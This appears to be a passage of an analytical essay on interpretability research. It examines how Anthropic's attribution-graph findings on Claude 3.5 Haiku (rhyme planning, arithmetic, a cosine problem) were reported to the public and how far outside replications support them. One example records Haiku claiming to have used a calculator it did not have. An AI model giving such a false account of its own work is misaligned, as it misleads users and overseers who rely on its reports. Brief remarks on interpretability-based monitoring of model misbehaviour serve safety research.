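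Natural language autoencoders have the same basic limit as SAEs, because they describe an activation and not the computation that produced it. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that would describe what happens between two layers. It would probably inherit transcoders' problem, since a description could predict the later activation without following the network's own steps. A new difficulty is that the verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it may infer something from an activation that the original network never inferred.

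### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the Haiku attribution graphs, announced that it had moved away from trying to explain a network completely by breaking it into parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a new focus on work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons for the change are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is a less dependable way to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models have already behaved badly. Methods that turn activations into text have been easier to apply, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on them, although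 the team doesn't yet trust them as the main safeguard.

Detecting bad behaviour and explaining how a network produces it call for different evidence. Researchers can test a monitor by counting how many known cases of bad behaviour it catches, even if its descriptions are partly wrong. That count would not show whether the descriptions match the steps the network took.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress more directly. Both teams were deciding how to spend their time, so their choices are weak evidence about whether a complete explanation is possible. Bushnaq and colleagues still hope to reach one by combining explanations of single predictions into larger ones, but they don't yet know whether those explanations are robust enough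 to combine.

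## How are findings about replacement models reported?

None of these methods closes the gap completely, so the wording of a finding matters. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good test case because the company published the same results on March 27, 2025, in both a pair of long papers for researchers and a short announcement for everyone else, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

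In their paper on Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues write that they "cannot use attribution graphs to draw conclusions with certainty" about the model itself, because the graphs describe the replacement model. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the replacement model and describes an "AI microscope" for looking inside Claude. The paper also uses the microscope comparison, which obscures the difference between Haiku and the replacement model, because a microscope shows the specimen itself.

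### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected that Haiku had improvised, writing word by word until it had to find an ending that rhymed and made sense. But it might also have chosen the ending first and written towards it.

In the attribution graph for "rabbit", some of the most important features were active on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which supported "say rabbit" features at the end of the line.

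The researchers then tested this on Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the middle of the line, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer contained "like a", as expected if Haiku had used those words to lead up to an animal.

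In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so it isn't entirely clear how they counted successes.

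In its announcement, Anthropic summarized this finding as "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The evidence for planning in the carrot couplet is good, and "many words" fairly describes the six that come before "rabbit", but "will" suggests that Claude does this as a rule. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "often" activates features for possible endings, and they add in a note that they found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the dictionary may lack features for the planned words in the other poems, or that Haiku may not always plan. Anthropic left this note out of the announcement.

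The true share could be higher than half if the dictionary missed some plans, or lower if Haiku sometimes has an active feature for a possible ending but doesn't use it. The 70% doesn't resolve this, because it measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers inserted. Haiku might follow an inserted plan even in a poem for which it would have made no plan of its own.

### Adding 36 and 59

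When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the graph estimates the size of the answer, with features such as "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

The announcement reports that, when adding, "Claude employs multiple computational paths that work in parallel", one to approximate the sum and one to find the last digit. This is a safer claim than one in the paper, where Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers". Interventions on Haiku support the two paths, but they don't show that the model stores a table, because a transcoder can represent addition with lookup features even if the network doesn't.

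Lindsey and colleagues have good evidence that the last-digit feature matters outside ordinary sums. In a list of citations, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. The "6 plus 9" feature used in ordinary sums was active here too, and when the researchers replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, Haiku predicted 1998.

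Anthropic also announced that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. "Seems" is a reasonable hedge, but Haiku's description differs from the graph less than the announcement suggests, since both include adding 6 and 9. For the tens, the graph shows an estimate of the whole sum and no sign of carrying. That is evidence against carrying only if the graph would have shown it.

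### "No evidence at all" of a calculation

The same question matters much more in the cosine example. While solving a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. In the announcement, Anthropic says that its techniques "reveal no evidence at all of that calculation having occurred" and describes Claude as "just coming up with an answer, any answer".

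Lindsey and colleagues report the same absence in the paper, but add that "we can't rule out that the model is performing computations we can't see". Haiku might, for instance, be making an informed guess. The cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0. About 29% of random angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those ranges cover only 10% of the possible values. A model that had learned this could favour certain digits without calculating the cosine.

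How much the missing evidence tells us depends on how often the method would detect a calculation that was there. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone looks at the graph, that Haiku calculated the answer, and let $q$ be the probability that the graph would show such a calculation. If graphs never show calculations that didn't happen, then after finding nothing the probability is

$$P(\text{calculated} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

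Suppose $p$ is 50%. If the method detects 95% of calculations, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If it detects only half of them, the probability is still 33%. Nobody has measured this detection rate, $q$, for this kind of prompt. Some of the computation is in error nodes and attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

Anthropic's conclusion is probably still right, because $p$ was already low. To find this cosine in radians, Haiku would first have to subtract 3,727 full turns from the angle, and it is hard to see how it could do that without writing out steps. If $p$ was 2% and the method detects half of all calculations, finding none lowers the probability to 1%. Most of the confidence in the conclusion then comes from the difficulty of the problem rather than from the graph.

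Lindsey and colleagues make much the same argument about safety. They write that failing to find a problem in a model with their methods would be only "a very modest update" against the model being dangerous, because they might well have missed it. The announcement would have been better with a similar caveat about the cosine.

A related example in the announcement has much stronger support. When the user suggested a final answer of 4, Haiku worked backwards. The next step was to multiply by 5, so reaching 4 required a cosine of 0.8, which is what Haiku wrote. Inhibiting the features on this path moved its answer away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the suggestion. When the problem required the square root of 64 instead, Haiku always found 8, whatever the hint. This last test doesn't depend on trusting the replacement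 model, because the researchers changed only the prompt and looked only at the output.

### The caveats Anthropic gave the public

In its announcement, Anthropic warns that even on short prompts its method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", and that the mechanisms it finds may include "artifacts based on our tools". Readers are likely to see these warnings because they come before the results. Anthropic also explains that it changed Claude's internal state and checked what happened, so readers learn that the evidence includes experiments as well as a diagram.

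Readers can't tell from a general warning which findings it affects. The warning applies fully to the missing cosine calculation and much less to the rhyme that changed from "rabbit" to "habit", but the announcement presents both with similar confidence. On the Dallas prompt, it says that Claude combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", although the paper also reports a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

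The announcement also leaves out the paper's estimate that attribution graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they warn that this is hard to quantify. A reader who sees ten case studies and no failures will naturally assume that the method usually works.

The selection also favors tidy mechanisms, because they are more likely to produce graphs that people can understand. Haiku's typical computation may therefore be messier than the published examples, even if every example is correct.

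OpenAI had handled a similar choice differently in June 2024, when it announced its SAE for GPT-4. Its researchers had two measures of the gap. Loss recovered was 98.2%, and GPT-4 running on the reconstructed activations performed like a model trained with roughly 10% of the compute. OpenAI gave the public the second, less flattering figure. People with no background in the field can understand it and see that the SAE misses a lot, whereas "a fraction" could mean almost anything. Anthropic had no single measure as neat for its graphs, but it could have given the figure of a quarter.

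### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the rhyme experiment on Haiku, because the model and its dictionary are private. They have tested other models instead, with mixed results.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. It produced the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for SAE features associated with a later word, where suppressing the feature early removed that word and changed the words before it. No feature met these conditions, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end.

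In their abstract, Nainani and colleagues state that Gemma solves the task "through improvisation", but in the body of the paper they call this a "working hypothesis". The second wording is better because they required the features they examined to account for only 60% of the model's prediction. A plan could have been in the rest, like the missing calculation in the cosine problem.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed models' rhymes without using dictionaries. They took the average activation over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average over first lines with another, and added the difference at a single token. In nearly all of 23 open models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It produced the original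 rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line were leading towards it.

They call this kind of planning "a universal mechanism", but the last word of the first line was the only place where their method worked in every model. If that word is "pain" and the change makes it look like "sick", even a model that checks what to rhyme with only at the end of the next line would produce a new rhyme. The filled-in words are better evidence of planning. At the newline, where Haiku's plan seemed to be, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

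Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the newline more directly. In the largest Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models they studied, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the newline. They then replaced this activation with one from a line with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of its answers at the most effective layer, though with only five pairs of prompts, the uncertainty range is 48% to 78%. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never switched, so only Gemma used the rhyme information that all three models had at the newline.

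This is the best independent support for the Haiku result because it finds a similar mechanism without using a replacement model. It also shows that size isn't enough, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish choosing a word in advance from writing towards it. Using transcoders, they find both in Qwen3 14B on a simple task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model activates features for "accountant", and these lead it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, they could change the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach, so they found little sign that Qwen3 writes towards its rhymes. This isn't a fully independent test, because Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped to write the Haiku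 papers. Maar's paper also shares an author with the Haiku papers.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the closest attempt to repeat the original method. Jacopin used open cross-layer transcoders for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyming word affected the rhyme only when it was done right before the model had to produce the rhyme. When Jacopin injected a word at the newline and let one model write the whole line, 703 of 720 lines began with that word and the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

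The transcoder might have lacked the right features, so Jacopin also replaced the whole newline activation in Gemma 2 2B with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin calls the results "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", since Haiku is a far larger model and may work differently.

It is quite believable that Haiku plans some rhymes at the newline, but it would be wrong to assume that language models in general do. We can't tell from these tests how often Haiku does it.

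### What others kept and what they dropped

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* presents the planning result as fact. It reports that Claude "begins by selecting appropriate rhyming words", and that changing the target words produces "an entirely different poem". In the experiments, however, only the second line changed.

Summaries sometimes lose a caveat by dropping a single word. Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs let them "partially trace" the steps a model takes. In the link post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes almost the same sentence but starts at "trace", which omits "partially". Ingram, writing on a personal site, also leaves out the word, but keeps the more important point that the graphs generate hypotheses, which Anthropic then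 tests. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps", so a public announcement can include the caveat.

Researchers do not always report these findings carefully. Nainani and colleagues refer to a task on which Haiku "was previously shown to plan", without mentioning the half of the poems in which nobody found a plan. Maar and colleagues accurately describe the Haiku evidence as "limited to a small number of persuasive examples", but then call their own result "universal".

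A claim of replication can change when someone checks exactly what was replicated. In an April 2026 paper, Jacopin described the planning result as replicating "in shape" on two small open models, because the intervention worked at only one token. In those models, that token was the last one in the prompt, right before the rhyme, whereas in Haiku it was the newline. By September, Jacopin had split the claim into three parts: the intervention works at a single token, that token is the newline, and the network stores a plan there. Only the first part had replicated. Random directions also had their largest effect at the last token of the prompt, though a much smaller one.

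Jacopin also found that earlier code had read activations from the wrong place in the network and reported rhyme features that were inactive. An earlier version of the September paper stated as a finding that these models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin wrote instead that the tests did not recover a plan.

### Four levels of claim

Most of these problems come from evidence for one kind of claim appearing in the wording of another. The table separates four kinds, using the rhyme experiment as the example:

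| Claim | Model wording | Numbers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary contains a feature | "Our dictionary has a feature that is active mainly on text about rabbits." | How often the label is right, and how often the feature misses text that fits it; dictionary size, L0 and variance explained; how often the feature reappears in other training runs |
| The replacement model computes this way | "In the replacement model, a 'rabbit' feature at the newline helps to produce 'rabbit'." | The graph's completeness and replacement scores after pruning; how often the replacement model agrees with the original without error terms; the share of prompts that gave a usable graph |
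| Changing this direction changes the network's output | "Injecting this feature at the newline made Haiku end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases." | The number of prompts and how researchers chose them; the layer, token and strength; the probability before and after; the effect of random directions of the same size |
| The network computes this way | "Haiku chose 'rabbit' before it wrote this line, and used that choice to write it." | How many predictions succeeded and failed; results from tests that don't use the dictionary; how much of the behaviour the mechanism explains; how often it appears on prompts nobody selected |

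The wording in the first row avoids saying that Haiku has a rabbit feature, which a good label can't establish.

The second claim must be supported by results obtained without error terms, since error terms guarantee that the replacement model matches the original. It should also include the phrase "in the replacement model" whenever it is repeated. The phrase is easy to drop because the sentence is shorter and sounds more interesting without it.

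For the third claim, the actual probabilities matter more than the ratio between them. In one of Jacopin's experiments, an intervention made the injected word 33,860 times as likely, but this raised its probability to only 0.9%. The same experiment with a different feature gave a ratio of just 3.5. Jacopin also points out that Anthropic gives no numerical strength for its rhyme intervention, so readers can't tell how far it pushed Haiku from its normal state.

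The third claim doesn't require the first two. For example, Ma and Rui copied whole activations in Gemma 3 27B, without using features or graphs, and showed that the newline affects the rhyme. But the third claim doesn't establish the fourth, because a network may respond to a change in its activations that its own computation doesn't normally produce.

People usually want to make the fourth claim, and sometimes the evidence supports it. For the carrot couplet, Haiku's changed ending, its changed wording earlier in the line and the lack of any effect at other tokens all fit the same account, which supports a statement about this line. "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" is a statement about Claude's general behaviour, and supporting it would require a count over many ordinary poems. With the evidence in the paper, Anthropic could have written, "Claude sometimes picks a rhyme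 before it starts the line. We found signs of this in about half of the poems we examined."

Researchers who claim that something is absent should also report how often their method detects it when it is present. If nobody has measured that rate, they should say so. For the cosine example, they could write, "We found no sign that Claude calculated the answer, but our method could have missed it, and we don't know how often it misses such calculations."
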